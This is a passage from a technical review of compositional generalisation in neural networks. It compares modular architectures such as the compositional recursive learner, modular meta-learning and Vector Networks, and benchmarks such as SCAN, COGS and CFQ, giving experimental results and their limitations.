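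The exact number of modules mattered less when the learner had enough of each kind. With one or three reducers and five or eight translators, it did about equally well on longer expressions. The experimenters still had to know that the task needed both kinds.

### Rotated, scaled and shifted digits

The third task uses MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Arithmetic expressions come already divided into tokens, but an image comes with no such indication of which transformations produced it. Chang and colleagues placed each digit on a larger black background and applied two or three changes, always in the same order. The possible changes were making the digit larger or smaller, rotating it 45 degrees left or right, and shifting it to one of the four edges. The learner had to undo these changes well enough for a classifier already trained on ordinary digits to recognise the result.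 It received a reward only when the classifier identified the digit correctly.

The experimenters used 16 of the 20 combinations of two changes for training, two for validation and two for testing. They also held out all 16 combinations of three changes. They compared the learner with two monolithic networks. One was a convolutional network, the standard design for images at the time. It started as the trained classifier and continued training on the altered digits. The other was a spatial transformer, which estimates a geometric correction for an image and applies it before classification.

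In Chang's dissertation, the convolutional network was the most accurate on the training combinations, the spatial transformer on new combinations of two changes, and the compositional recursive learner on combinations of three. The learner's accuracy was comparable with that of the others on the first two tests, but on the third, both monolithic networks achieved less than a third of its accuracy. Chang puts the learner's advantage on the third test at about 40 per cent, which must mean percentage points if both figures are right. The learner's own accuracy would then be below 60 per cent, so it was much better than the alternatives at longer combinations but far from reliable. The spatial transformer's lead on new combinations of two changes is weak evidence because that test used only two combinations.

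The spatial transformer's failure on three changes is informative because the network could in principle have corrected all three in one step. Rotating, scaling and shifting an image amounts to a single geometric change that six numbers can describe, and the network can set all six at once. However, it did not learn to correct three changes from examples with two.

In one example, the experimenters had enlarged a digit and then shifted it left. The learner shrank it and then shifted it right, instead of undoing the steps in reverse order. In some runs, it also used the module designed for rotation to change a digit's size, so a module's label does not always match what the module learns.

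The experimenters gave the learner more help here than in arithmetic. They restricted modules to particular types of change and supplied twelve for shifts, matching the number of different shifts in the images (four directions in three sizes). They started training without shifts and increased them gradually, because starting with large shifts made learning unstable. They also stopped each run after the number of steps used to alter the image, which in effect gave the controller the number of corrections to make, two or three. The monolithic networks did not receive this number, which may explain part of the learner's advantage on combinations of three. The experiment does not show how the learner would do if it had to decide when to stop.

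*Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a later paper on the auction-based method, used a simpler task. It combined one of two rotations with one of four shifts, which gives eight combinations of two changes each, so it did not repeat the test on combinations of three.

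## Other networks with built-in modules

Other networks with built-in modules differ from the compositional recursive learner in what the designer supplies. The designer may provide the transformations or let the network learn them, and may do the same with their order.

Neural programmer-interpreters, which Scott Reed and Nando de Freitas introduced in 2015, start with basic actions, such as writing a digit or moving a pointer, and learn from step-by-step examples which action to take next. Neural module networks, which Jacob Andreas and colleagues developed for answering questions about images, learn their modules, but in the first version a language parser used the question to determine how the modules connected. Routing networks learn both the modules and a router that chooses among them. *Modular meta-learning* (Alet, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2018) also trains the modules, but searches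 for a new arrangement for each task instead of training a controller.

| | Designer supplies the order | System finds the order |
|---|---|---|
| Designer supplies the transformations | ordinary computer programs | neural programmer-interpreters |
| Network learns the transformations | the first neural module networks | routing networks, the compositional recursive learner, modular meta-learning |

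In modular meta-learning, the designer chooses a scheme for combining modules, such as "apply one module to the output of another" or "add the outputs of two modules", and the search is limited to arrangements that fit the scheme. Training alternates between trying a random change to each task's arrangement and adjusting the modules' weights. Early on, the method often accepts changes that make the results worse, because if each task were immediately given the module that fitted it best, one module could end up with all the tasks while another received no training.

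In one experiment, Alet and colleagues built tasks by adding pairs of functions from a set of 16, such as the square and the absolute value. The system trained on 230 tasks without seeing any of the 16 functions alone. Given 16 examples of a new task, it had a loss of 0.4, on a scale where always predicting the average gives about 100. MAML, a method that learns starting weights that can be quickly adjusted to a new task, had a loss of 8.0. Of the system's 20 modules, 13 each learned one of the functions, two both learned the absolute value, one was close to two similar functions, and four were useless.

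The modules in this experiment and in several experiments below work side by side. Such experiments can show whether modules learn separate, reusable functions, but they don't test whether errors build up along a chain of modules.

### Why modules may not specialise

Separate modules do not automatically learn separate jobs. Suppose a network that works modulo 10 trains only on "add 3, then double". Its first module might learn to add 4, and its second to subtract 1 before doubling. Starting from 4, they give 8 and then 4, which is correct. But if a correct "negate" module follows the first, the answer is 2 instead of 3. Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *On The Specialization of Neural Modules*, describe modules that work only with each other as coupled. They report that earlier work found this problem in neural module networks, and that the compositional recursive learner had it too.

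Jarvis and colleagues analysed a family of simple navigation tasks to find out when modules specialise. One task has eight objects that differ in size, shape and colour, and each object also has its own identity tag. For each object, the network must output left and right turns that depend only on the three features, and a memorised behaviour unique to that object. The network could fit the training data by learning the turns from either the features or the tags, but only the features help with an object that was absent from training.

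Their definition of systematicity uses rank, the number of independent directions in which data vary. For a linear mapping, this is also the number of independent examples needed to determine it. Let X and Y be all the input and output features, and let Ωx and Ωy be the compositional ones (here, the object's three features and the turns). Systematic generalisation means identifying and learning a part of the dataset for which

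rank E[ΩxΩxᵀ] < rank E[XXᵀ] and rank E[ΩyΩxᵀ] < rank E[YXᵀ],

where E is the average over the whole population. In the example, the full dataset has rank 8 because every object has its own tag, so a network needs all eight objects to learn the full mapping. The features alone have rank 3. Three randomly chosen objects are enough to determine the turns with a probability of 57 per cent, and four objects with a probability of 91 per cent. A network that learned this part separately would therefore usually need only half of the objects.

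Jarvis and colleagues then worked out the exact course of training for linear networks, whose outputs are weighted sums of their inputs. They proved that a dense network, in which all units in neighbouring layers are connected, never becomes systematic on any dataset in the family. The tags and the features both predict the turns during training, so gradient descent gives weight to both. Using one module for the turns and another for the memorised behaviours removes some of the interference, but the turns module still fails if it receives the tags. Only a network that separates both the inputs and the outputs becomes systematic. Any reliance on the tags counts as a failure, even if the network would still choose the right turns for a new object.

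The same thing could happen in a more realistic task. Suppose a module is meant to detect red, but many of the red training images contain a Ferrari logo. The module may learn to detect the logo instead, and then be of little use for finding a red ball.

They also tested nonlinear networks on images of three handwritten digits side by side. The network had to give each digit separately and identify the whole number as one of 1,000 categories. In a network that shared its layers between the two jobs, learning the whole numbers interfered with learning the digits. When each job had its own layers, with half as many filters, the error on the digits fell to nearly zero in both training and testing. Both sets of layers received the full image, so in this task, where the input had no identity tags, it was enough to separate the outputs.

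Another way to encourage specialisation is to make modules compete. In *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, Rossigneux and Haroun (2026) divided a layer of an image classifier into groups of neurons and kept only the group with the strongest response active for each image. To prevent one group from handling every image, which is also a risk for the compositional recursive learner's modules, they added two terms to the training objective, one favouring a clear winner for each image and the other favouring equal use of all groups.

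On 100 classes of photographs, accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of an ordinary network's. Classes from the same broad category, such as dogs or vehicles, went to the same group about three times as often as they would by chance. In a comparison network where all groups stayed active during training, the groups also specialised, but they came to depend on each other and did not work well alone. The experiment shows that groups can specialise without anyone assigning them jobs, but they specialised in kinds of image, and the test did not require the groups to work in new combinations.

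### Modules and the amount of training data

The main theoretical argument for modules is that they can reduce the training data needed. For example, suppose ten points are enough to trace a function of one variable. At the same spacing, a function of six variables needs a million points. If that function is a sum of six one-variable functions, a network that learns them separately might need only about ten values of each variable.

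Boopathy, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity*, developed a mathematical model of this difference. In their model, the part of the target function that a monolithic network with p weights can't represent is proportional to

(p + 1)^(−Ω^(−m)),

where m is the number of input dimensions and Ω is a constant greater than 1. As m grows, the outer exponent approaches zero, so adding weights helps less and less. In a modular network, each module reads only a b-dimensional summary of the input, and b replaces m in the formula. The number of examples needed then no longer grows with m. The model assumes that the network is a linear function of its weights, that the module outputs are added together, and that the task has the same modular form as the network.

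Boopathy and colleagues tested networks on functions of two to nine variables. Each function was a sum of wave-shaped functions along different directions in the input space. Their modular network was also a sum of functions along single directions, but it had to learn the directions. When it started from random weights, it needed more examples than the monolithic network to reach the same error.

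The paper improved the modular network by choosing its starting directions before the main training. The method looks for directions along which small weights can fit the data, assuming that wrong directions require larger weights. With this start, the modules found directions close to the true ones, and the network needed fewer examples than either alternative. The number of examples needed still grew with the number of dimensions, contrary to the theory. The paper attributes this growth to the difficulty of training modular networks.

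The randomly initialised modular network did better than the monolithic one on two other tasks. In one, the waves spread out from points instead of running along straight lines. In the other, Compositional CIFAR-10, the network has to classify each of several small photographs joined together. The test below used six photographs, in combinations of classes that were absent from training.

| Network | Waves from points (test loss) | Six photographs (accuracy, %) |
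|---|---|---|
| Monolithic | 1.302 | 42.56 |
| Modular, random start | 0.555 | 45.26 |
| Modular, chosen start | 0.393 | 49.90 |

The photograph test is limited evidence for compositional generalisation, because new class combinations caused little difficulty, even for the monolithic network. Without the restriction on class combinations, the three networks scored 42.92, 45.66 and 50.49 per cent, only 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points higher than with it. The modules did make the network better at recognising photographs.

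Neither of these studies explains how a network could discover the right division by itself. In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025) trained a fully connected network on four unrelated functions, each with its own input and output. With ordinary training, the network mixed the four inputs and then separated them again. When they added noise that grew with each unit's activity, the network formed four separate channels. Noise of constant size did not have this effect.

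This happens because a mixed network relies on irrelevant signals cancelling out, and noise makes the cancellation inexact. Qian and colleagues obtained similar results without noise by adding a penalty to the training objective. For each connection, the penalty is the squared weight times the squared activity of the sending unit, so it is largest for strong connections from active units.

But the network needs a great deal of data to find the separate channels. To learn that an output doesn't depend on a particular input, it needs examples close enough together to show the effect of each input. For D inputs, Qian and colleagues estimate the number of examples as approximately

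βD(L/Δ)^D,

where L is the range of each input, Δ is the distance over which the function is nearly a straight line, and β allows for errors in the estimate. If L is ten times Δ, going from two inputs to four multiplies the requirement by 200. Their experiments also found exponential growth.

Networks that start out modular avoid this search. In a second experiment, networks were trained to compute a bell-shaped function of two variables, with its peak at zero. They trained only on points where both variables had the same sign and were tested on points where the signs differed. Each variable took positive and negative values in training, so only the pairing of signs was new. A network with a separate module for each variable was usually about as accurate on the new pairings as on the old ones, while the fully connected network did much worse on the new ones. The modules had learned to square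 their inputs, which is the right first step for computing this function.

In about two or three of every 20 runs, however, the modular network learned to square the inputs but keep their signs, and its later layers ignored the sign of the sum. This gives the right answer whenever the inputs have the same sign. With inputs of 0.5 and −0.5, the signed squares cancel, and in the simplest version of this solution the output is 1 instead of the correct 0.37. The network had exactly the right modules, but both this solution and the correct one fit the training data. Qian and colleagues excluded the five best and five worst runs when averaging, so their average for the modular network does not reflect these failures.

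### Vector Networks

Each layer of a Vector Network has a library of very small modules rather than a few large ones. Pokel and Grewe (2026) call these modules weight atoms in *Learning Compositional Latent Structure with Vector Networks*. Each atom pairs an input pattern s with an output pattern u. For every input, the network searches for a few atoms whose input patterns, in suitable amounts, add up to that input. It then adds up their output patterns in the same amounts and passes the sum to the next layer.

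To find the amounts, the network minimises an energy. For an input x, the energy of a layer is

½‖x − Sg‖² + λ‖g‖₁ + ½‖h − Ug‖²,

where g lists the amounts, and S and U contain the input and output patterns. The first term measures how badly the atoms reconstruct the input. The second favours using few atoms, and the third measures disagreement with h, a signal from the layer above. After finding the amounts, training adjusts only the atoms in use. A Vector Network therefore learns its transformations and selects them separately for each input, but by optimisation instead of with a controller.

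In the most demanding test, networks predicted the accelerations of moving bodies. Each training example had five bodies and one type of force: gravity, springs, drag or a sideways force that depends on velocity. The test examples combined two to four of these forces and sometimes had only three or four bodies. Pokel and Grewe report that a three-layer Vector Network clearly outperformed all the alternatives, including a transformer, a graph network and Mamba, another sequence-processing design. When they reduced the number of bodies from five to three, Mamba's error outside the training distribution grew about a hundredfold, while the Vector Network's barely changed. When the networks were applied repeatedly to simulate five seconds of motion, the Vector Network stayed closest to the true positions on average in five of six conditions.

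They also trained networks to reconstruct images of single handwritten digits, and tested them on sums, differences and overlays of several digits. In the hardest conditions, the Vector Network's error was about one-tenth that of autoencoders, which compress an input and then reconstruct it. In another experiment, they trained the networks to reconstruct the change in an image caused by a single rotation, shift or change of size, and tested them on larger changes and on several digits changing together. The autoencoders' error increased steadily, while the Vector Network's rose more slowly.

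These image tests require less than the compositional recursive learner's digit task, in which it had to choose a sequence of corrections. A Vector Network's reconstruction is a weighted sum by design, so it can reconstruct the sum of two digit images by adding the atoms for each. Pokel and Grewe acknowledge that reconstruction can allow shortcuts, since a strong network may simply preserve its input. In their experiment with wave-like signals, Mamba and the transformer reconstructed the hardest new signals more accurately than the Vector Network, with errors of 0.0008 and 0.0015 respectively, compared with 0.0042.

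The ranking changed when the experimenters hid the last quarter of each signal. The Vector Network's error was then 0.39, the transformer's 1.48 and Mamba's 1.76. This is a harder test of what the networks have learned, but it gave an advantage to the Vector Network, which could fill in the missing part and revise its estimate five times, while the other networks received zeros in the hidden positions. On hidden parts of familiar signals, an autoencoder had a lower error than the Vector Network (0.18 compared with 0.55).

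Pokel and Grewe describe compositional generalisation as a structural property of their design, but their own analysis makes it conditional. For an idealised version of the network, they show that it can identify k mechanisms acting together if

k < ½(1 + 1/μ),

where μ is the greatest similarity between the output patterns of any two atoms. If μ is 0.1, the guarantee covers five mechanisms, but if μ is 0.5, it covers only one. The atoms must also have learned the separate mechanisms accurately. In practice, the search for atoms also makes a Vector Network much slower than an ordinary network.

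### How much the designer supplies

One objection to this evidence is that the designers supplied the structure the networks are credited with finding, and in several cases this is partly true. Boopathy and colleagues gave all the modules in the photograph task the same weights because every photograph poses the same problem. Alet and colleagues had their system add the outputs of two modules in a task where every target was the sum of two functions. Jarvis and colleagues built the division into their fully divided network, so the network did not have to find it.

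The modules still had to learn part of the solution. The scheme "add two modules" contains no information about the 16 functions that the modules recovered, and the modules in the bell-curve task learned to square their inputs without being designed to. A suitable structure also doesn't guarantee success, since the randomly initialised modular network did worse than a monolithic one. In the force experiment, Pokel and Grewe included a network with a hand-built part for each type of force. This network contained more information about the task than the Vector Network did, but it did worse on mixed forces.

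They also tested the objection more directly, in a task where a network receives two coordinates and draws a spot at that position. Training left out the centre of the image. The full version of their network had several hand-built parts that helped it treat the two coordinates separately, and its error in the new region was 1.31 times its error in the familiar one. As they removed these parts one by one, the ratio changed to 1.56, then 1.47 and finally 1.19, so the hand-built parts were not necessary for generalisation in this task. But the task is very simple, and the final version still represented everything as a sum of a few atoms, which suits the task well.

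Modules helped less where the designers did not know the true structure. Alet and colleagues applied their modular method to a robot pushing objects across different surfaces. For familiar objects, its loss was 16.7, compared with 18.5 for MAML. For new objects, the losses were nearly equal, at 17.1 for the modular method and 16.9 for MAML. Combining the two methods gave a loss of 14.9 for familiar objects but 17.0 for new ones. In predicting human movements, the modular method had a loss of 77.0 for new kinds of action, and MAML had 77.7. These losses are far above the 0.4 that the modular method achieved on sums of functions, where the designers had chosen a scheme that matched the task exactly.

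## Benchmarks that hold out combinations

Most of the experiments above used tasks designed to study one kind of network. A benchmark fixes the training and test examples, so researchers can compare very different systems on the same held-out combinations. In each of the five benchmarks below, the system has to turn one string of symbols into another. Most of the systems tested on them are monolithic networks.

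### SCAN: navigation commands

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, introduced SCAN, a set of 20,910 simple commands, each with one correct sequence of actions. For example, "jump opposite left and walk thrice" becomes LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK. When they split the commands randomly into training and test sets, their best recurrent network got 99.8 per cent of the test commands right.

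Two other splits hold out combinations. In the added-primitive split, one command appears in training only by itself, while the others also appear in combinations such as "run twice". The test uses that one command in combinations. The best network scored 90.3 per cent when the command was "turn left", but only 1.2 per cent when it was "jump". The action LTURN is also part of the answer to commands like "walk left", so the network had plenty of evidence about how to use it, whereas JUMP appeared only as the answer to "jump". In one network, the activations for "run" were similar to those for "look" and "walk", but the activations for "jump" were not similar to those for any other command, so the network had not learned that "jump" was the same sort of word.

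Lake and Baroni then added some combinations containing "jump" to the training set. Accuracy on the remaining combinations was 38.3 per cent with 8 added and 88.4 per cent with 32. Even the high score for "turn left" did not come from a general rule, since one network carried out "jump right and turn left twice" correctly but failed on "jump right and turn left".

In the length split, training commands need at most 22 actions and test commands need 24 to 48. The best network scored 20.8 per cent, or 60.2 per cent if the experimenters told it when to stop. The split also tests a pattern missing from training, because "walk around left thrice" takes 24 actions and so no command with that pattern can appear there. *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (2020) points out that about 80 per cent of the test commands contain this pattern.

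Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *The Devil is in the Detail*, moved the cutoff to separate the two difficulties. Their best transformer used relative positions, which encode the distance between tokens rather than each token's place in the sequence. It scored 20 per cent with the original cutoff of 22 actions and 100 per cent with a cutoff of 26. None of their transformers with absolute positions scored above 36 per cent at any cutoff. So relative positions largely solved the length problem, but only once training included the missing pattern.

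### Lookup tables and string operations

Liška, Kruszewski and Baroni (2018), in *Memorize or generalize?*, used operations with no pattern to learn. Each operation is a table that maps each three-bit string to a three-bit string. If table g turns 000 into 010 and table c turns 010 into 101, the correct output for "g, then c" starting from 000 is 010101, the intermediate result followed by the final one. The eight tables gave 64 ordered pairs, including each table paired with itself. Training included every pair with six of its eight possible inputs and held out the other two.

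This test therefore uses new inputs to familiar pairs of tables rather than new pairs. It still requires composition, because the tables are arbitrary. A network that treated each pair as a single table could at best work out which two final outputs were left over, and would have to guess which belonged to which input.

Liška and colleagues first checked that a recurrent network could represent a solution. When they trained its activations to follow a hand-designed procedure, it got 96 per cent of all single and paired lookups right without training on any pairs. But networks of the same design rarely learned a solution from examples alone. Of the 50,000 trained this way, only about 2 per cent scored above 80 per cent on the held-out inputs, and 0.75 per cent scored above 90. Success depended on accidents such as the order of the training examples, not on the initial weights. Later experiments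 on composing functions in transformers, including those of Ramesh and colleagues, use similar tasks.

PCFG SET, a benchmark by Hupkes and colleagues, uses operations on lists. One input is "swap_first_last copy remove_second E18 E15 Q6 , P15 L18 X10 I15 Y14". Working from the inside out, the system has to drop the second list, copy the first, and swap its first and last items, which gives "Q6 E15 E18". The original transformer architecture scored 72 per cent on systematicity (new combinations) and 50 per cent on productivity (longer sequences).

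### COGS: familiar words and phrases in new roles

In COGS, the system translates an English sentence into a logical form, which lists the things and events in the sentence and how they are related. For "A hedgehog ate the cake", the logical form records an eating event in which the hedgehog is the eater and the cake is what is eaten. In training, "hedgehog" appears only as the subject of a sentence. The test includes sentences like "The baby liked the hedgehog", where "hedgehog" is the object.

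*COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020) has 21 such gaps in its training set and 1,000 test sentences for each, generated from a grammar. Eighteen of the gaps concern single words, and three concern sentence structure. In one of the structural gaps, a phrase like "the cake on the plate" is always an object in training and always a subject in the test. In the other two, training sentences have at most two levels of nesting, as in "Emma said that Noah knew that the cat danced", and test sentences have three to twelve. The first networks tested scored 96 to 99 per cent on ordinary test sentences but only 16 to 35 per cent on the gaps, and they did worst on the structural ones.

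Researchers disagree about why COGS is difficult for transformers. One explanation is that transformers are poor at recombining structures. *ReCOGS* (2023) attributes much of the difficulty to incidental details of how COGS writes its logical forms. Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026), in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, point to the training sentences, which contain hundreds of nouns but only three ways of building a noun phrase. The training data therefore provides plenty of evidence that nouns are interchangeable but very little evidence that noun phrases are.

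They tested this by adding other kinds of noun phrase to the training set, without using a phrase like "the cake on the plate" as a subject. Each row below includes the additions from the rows above it.

| Added to the training sentences | Accuracy on "the cake on the plate" as subject (%) |
|---|---|
| nothing (more sentences of the same kinds) | 1.7 |
| phrases like "a dog eating a bone", as subjects only | 6.2 |
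| the same phrases as objects too | 16.8 |
| adjectives | 26.0 |
| relative clauses ("a mouse that walked") | 55.4 |
| plurals | 69.3 |
| more verb tenses | 73.3 |
| two artificial kinds of noun phrase | 92.4 |

The verb tenses are a useful check because they do not make the noun phrases more varied, and the small gain from them is well within the variation between runs. The result weakens the claim that transformers are inherently unable to recombine structures. It also suggests that low scores on this part of COGS are partly due to the benchmark itself.

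Researchers also disagree about whether the structural test is fair. Geiger and colleagues argued in 2019 that a training set should show each function with every form of argument it takes in the test. Moisio and colleagues reply that people easily understand a sentence whose subject has a structure they have never seen in that position, so it is reasonable to expect the same of a network.

### CFQ and compound divergence

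SCAN and COGS hold out combinations that their designers picked by hand. *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (Keysers, Schärli and colleagues, 2019) proposes a general way to measure how new the combinations in a test are, and applies it to CFQ, a set of 239,357 questions, mostly about films, that a system has to translate into database queries. For example, "Was M0 a screenwriter" becomes a query that counts the matches for "M0 is a film writer", where M0 stands for a person's name.

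A program generates every CFQ question from 443 rules and records which rules it used. The rules are called atoms, and the ways they combine are called compounds. In a simplified version, "directed", "produced", "Who … ?" and "Did … ?" are atoms, and "Who directed … ?" is a compound. If training includes "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", a good test would include "Who produced Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?". The test has the same atoms in the same proportions but combines them differently.

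To measure this, Keysers and colleagues count how often each atom and each compound occurs in the training set and in the test set. They give less weight to a compound that nearly always occurs inside the same larger one, so as not to count it twice. They then compare the two sets of frequencies using

divergence = 1 − Σ p^α q^(1−α),

where p is an item's share of the training set, q is its share of the test set, and the sum runs over all items. The divergence is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the two sets have nothing in common. For atoms, α is 0.5, which treats training and test equally. For compounds, α is 0.1, so that the main question is whether a compound occurs in training at all.

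For example, suppose the only compounds of the earlier digit operations are "add 3, then double" and "double, then add 3". Each uses both atoms once, so the atom divergence is always 0.

| Share of the two orders in training | Share in the test | Compound divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 10% | 10% and 90% | 0.15 |
| 100% and 0% | 10% and 90% | 0.87 |
| 100% and 0% | 0% and 100% | 1 |

Removing a compound that made up only a tenth of the training set raises the divergence from 0.15 to 0.87.

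In the last step, an algorithm divides the questions into training and test sets. Both sets start empty, and the algorithm adds questions to each in turn, always choosing one that keeps the two divergences close to their targets. It sometimes removes a question to avoid getting stuck. A maximum compound divergence (MCD) split has the highest compound divergence the algorithm can reach with an atom divergence of at most 0.02. For CFQ, this maximum is about 0.7.

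Three kinds of network scored over 97 per cent on random splits of CFQ but between 14.9 and 18.9 per cent on the MCD splits. Their most common mistake was to leave out part of the question, such as the words "executive produced". Accuracy fell steadily as compound divergence rose, and compound divergence predicted accuracy far better than the difference in length between training and test examples did.

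Tsarkov, Tihon and colleagues (2020) tested in *-CFQ* whether more data would close the gap. They trained transformers on between 10,000 and almost 900,000 questions, keeping the network size and number of training steps fixed. Even with the largest training sets, a moderate compound divergence of 0.2 led to about ten times as many errors as a random split. But accuracy on random splits stopped improving after a few hundred thousand questions, whereas accuracy at high divergence was still improving with the largest training sets. The experiments used one moderate-sized network, so they do not show what happens when the network grows along with the data.

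Compound divergence is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. It can rise because the test contains more unfamiliar combinations, which makes the test harder, or because the training set is more varied, which makes the test easier. Moisio and colleagues made 120 versions of the SCAN training set with different numbers of verbs and sentence patterns, and kept the test the same. Adding verbs and patterns made the training set less like the test, so divergence rose, but accuracy rose too, from at most 3 per cent to between 60 and 90 per cent.

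### What raised the scores

Some of the early failures came from the way researchers trained the networks. Kim and Linzen stopped training on COGS when performance on ordinary sentences stopped improving. Networks quickly get almost all ordinary sentences right, but they may still be improving on the held-out combinations. When Csordás and colleagues ran Kim and Linzen's program for longer, its score on those combinations rose from 35 to 65 per cent. Further changes, including a different scaling of the numbers that represent words and positions, raised it to 81 per cent. On PCFG SET, their transformers reached 96 per cent on systematicity and 85 per cent on productivity. The better and worse versions were equally accurate on ordinary test examples.

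Csordás and colleagues also used the same weights in every layer of some transformers. An operation learned at one depth is then available at every depth, much as the compositional recursive learner can use one reducer at any step. A layer with its own weights learns only the operations that training required at its depth.

*Making Transformers Solve Compositional Tasks* (Ontañón, Ainslie and colleagues, 2021) tested a wider range of designs. Adding a mechanism for copying input tokens to the output raised the COGS score of one small transformer from 17.7 to 52.0 per cent. Predicting an intermediate representation, which a fixed procedure then converted into the logical form, gave a score of 78.4 per cent. A similar step helps on CFQ. As *A Survey on Compositional Learning of AI Models* (2024) explains, the network then does not have to write out every combination, such as the four facts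 in "directed and produced M1 and M2". In both cases, the designer has done part of the transformation for the network. Changes to the position encoding, the copying mechanism and the size of the network all left accuracy on SCAN's "jump" test at about 1 per cent or less.

Other researchers built systems specifically for these tasks. One, from *Compositional Generalization by Learning Analytical Expressions* (2020), has separate parts for finding and solving subproblems, and it scored perfectly on SCAN. According to *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?* (2025), the methods with near-perfect scores need either extra generated data or drastic changes to the network that no one has shown to work at scale.

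Meta-learning changes the training examples but not the network's architecture. In Lake and Baroni (2023), *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, an ordinary network trains on a stream of small compositional tasks, each with its own grammar. A word's meaning can change from one task to the next, so the network has to work it out from a few examples and then use the word in new combinations. *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?* reports that methods of this kind have taken transformers above 70 per cent on the hardest SCAN and COGS splits. These methods train the network in the skill that the test measures, so handling new combinations is a familiar task even though each test item is still a new combination. This may be why Goodale and Mascarenhas found that such a network struggled with rules slightly outside its training range.

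Pretraining means training a network on a large body of general data before it learns the task. Orhan (2021), in *Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers*, found that pretraining improved scores on SCAN and COGS even when the data contained only languages other than English or only computer code. Pretraining on protein sequences mostly lowered them. To help, the pretraining data must therefore have something in common with the task, but it need not include the task's English words.

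How researchers use a pretrained model can matter more than the model itself. For the SCAN length split, *Induced Natural Language Rationales and Interleaved Markup Tokens Enable Extrapolation* (2022) lists a score of 8.2 per cent for a version of GPT-3 with further training on SCAN examples, and 99.7 per cent for a method called least-to-most prompting. In this method, described in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), the prompt includes 8 examples of how to break a long command into short ones and 14 of how to translate commands into actions. The model then works through the short commands in order. The examples show the model how to break commands down, which a network trained only on commands and answers has to discover. A version for more complicated sentences, in *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (2022), was competitive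 with earlier methods on CFQ and COGS while drawing its examples from less than 0.1 per cent of the training data.

The most recent scores in the table below come from *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*. It fine-tuned two language models from 2024, Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights) and Qwen 2.5 (7 billion). The ranges include versions that were then trained with reinforcement learning, which raised most scores by a few points. All figures are percentages of outputs that were fully correct.

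| Test | First scores | Small transformers, 2021 | Fine-tuned language models, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, "jump" | 1.2 | about 1 | – |
| SCAN, length | 20.8 | 20 | 12–23 |
| PCFG SET, systematicity | 72 | 96 | – |
| PCFG SET, productivity | 50 | 85 | – |
| COGS | 16–35 | 81 | 81–84 |
| CFQ, MCD splits | 15–19 | – | 79–84 |

CFQ shows the largest improvement. On the SCAN length split, the best fine-tuned version was less than three percentage points ahead of a small recurrent network from 2017, although prompting had nearly solved that split four years earlier. Scoring only complete answers hides some of what the fine-tuned models learned. The best one matched 92 per cent of the positions in the correct pattern of actions, but got only 23 per cent of whole sequences right. The strongest models of 2026 are far more capable than these two, so the last column does not show the limit of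 what language models can do.

COGS scores have barely moved since 2021. Of the benchmark's 21 gaps, 18 involve single words and three are structural, so a system that got all the single-word gaps right and all the structural ones wrong would score 86 per cent. A system could therefore score in the low eighties while failing almost completely on structure.

### Scores of pretrained models

These benchmarks work only if the experimenter controls all of the network's training data. For a network trained from scratch, "jump twice" is a new combination because the experimenter removed it from the training set. A pretrained model's training data probably contains "jump twice" many times, and "The cake on the table burned" is an ordinary English sentence. Moisio and colleagues make this point about the structural test in COGS, which pretrained models pass easily. The pretraining data may also include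 the tests themselves, since SCAN and the other benchmarks are available online.

*The Validity of Evaluation Results* (2023) replaced words in the benchmarks with words that were not in the pretraining data. Accuracy dropped sharply for pretrained models but not for models trained from scratch, so some of the pretrained models' apparent skill at combining words came from already knowing the words. The drop may overstate how much, because invented words could also be harder for a pretrained model to process for reasons unrelated to composition.

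For most pretrained models, no one can check whether a particular combination was in the training data. *Sequential Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2024) acknowledges this problem and checks indirectly by comparing scores on randomly chosen examples with scores on held-out combinations. The models did much worse on the held-out combinations. These low scores are still informative, because any earlier exposure to the combinations could only have raised them. A high score is harder to interpret, since the model may have composed familiar parts or seen the whole combination in training.

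Even without contamination, success on one benchmark is weak evidence about another. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argues that very simple models can do well on SCAN without composing anything, because each part of the output depends little on the rest. *The Validity of Evaluation Results* compared several benchmarks designed to measure compositional generalisation and found that they rank the same models in different orders. SCAN also contains some composition equivalence, since "walk twice" and "walk and walk" require the same actions, so a command can be new without requiring a new answer.

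## New sequences that compute old functions

A new sequence of modules may compute a function that a network has already learned as a whole. In SCAN, for example, "walk twice" and "walk and walk" produce the same actions. Pruthi and colleagues argue that such overlap explains much of transformers' apparent success at composing operations. They tested this with operations simple enough to check whether each new sequence computed a function already present in training.

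### Composition equivalence

Two sequences are equivalent over a set of inputs if they give the same output for every input in the set. Some sequences are equivalent over all inputs. For example, an identity module returns its input unchanged, so "identity, then sort" and "sort, then identity" compute the same function. When Ramesh and colleagues allowed the same four functions and the identity in all five positions, the 3,125 sequences computed only 1,365 different functions.

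Other equivalences hold only for some inputs. Suppose "filter" keeps the vowels in a string, "mode" returns the most common letter (the first alphabetically if there is a tie), and "sort" puts the letters in alphabetical order. Both "filter, mode, sort" and "mode, sort, filter" turn "banana" into "a". For "bubble", the first sequence gives "e", but the second gives nothing, because the most common letter is b and the filter removes it. The two sequences are equivalent for strings whose most common letter is a vowel.

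Pruthi and colleagues define the degree of shared equivalence as the proportion of test sequences that have an equivalent in training. If 30 of 40 test sequences have one, the degree is 75 per cent.

### Letter tables and string functions

The experiments used two sets of six modules. The first set contains random bijections, tables that replace each letter of the alphabet with a different one. Each table changes all six letters of a string. Random tables have no regularities to exploit, and in a check on 1,000 random strings, no two sequences of tables computed the same function.

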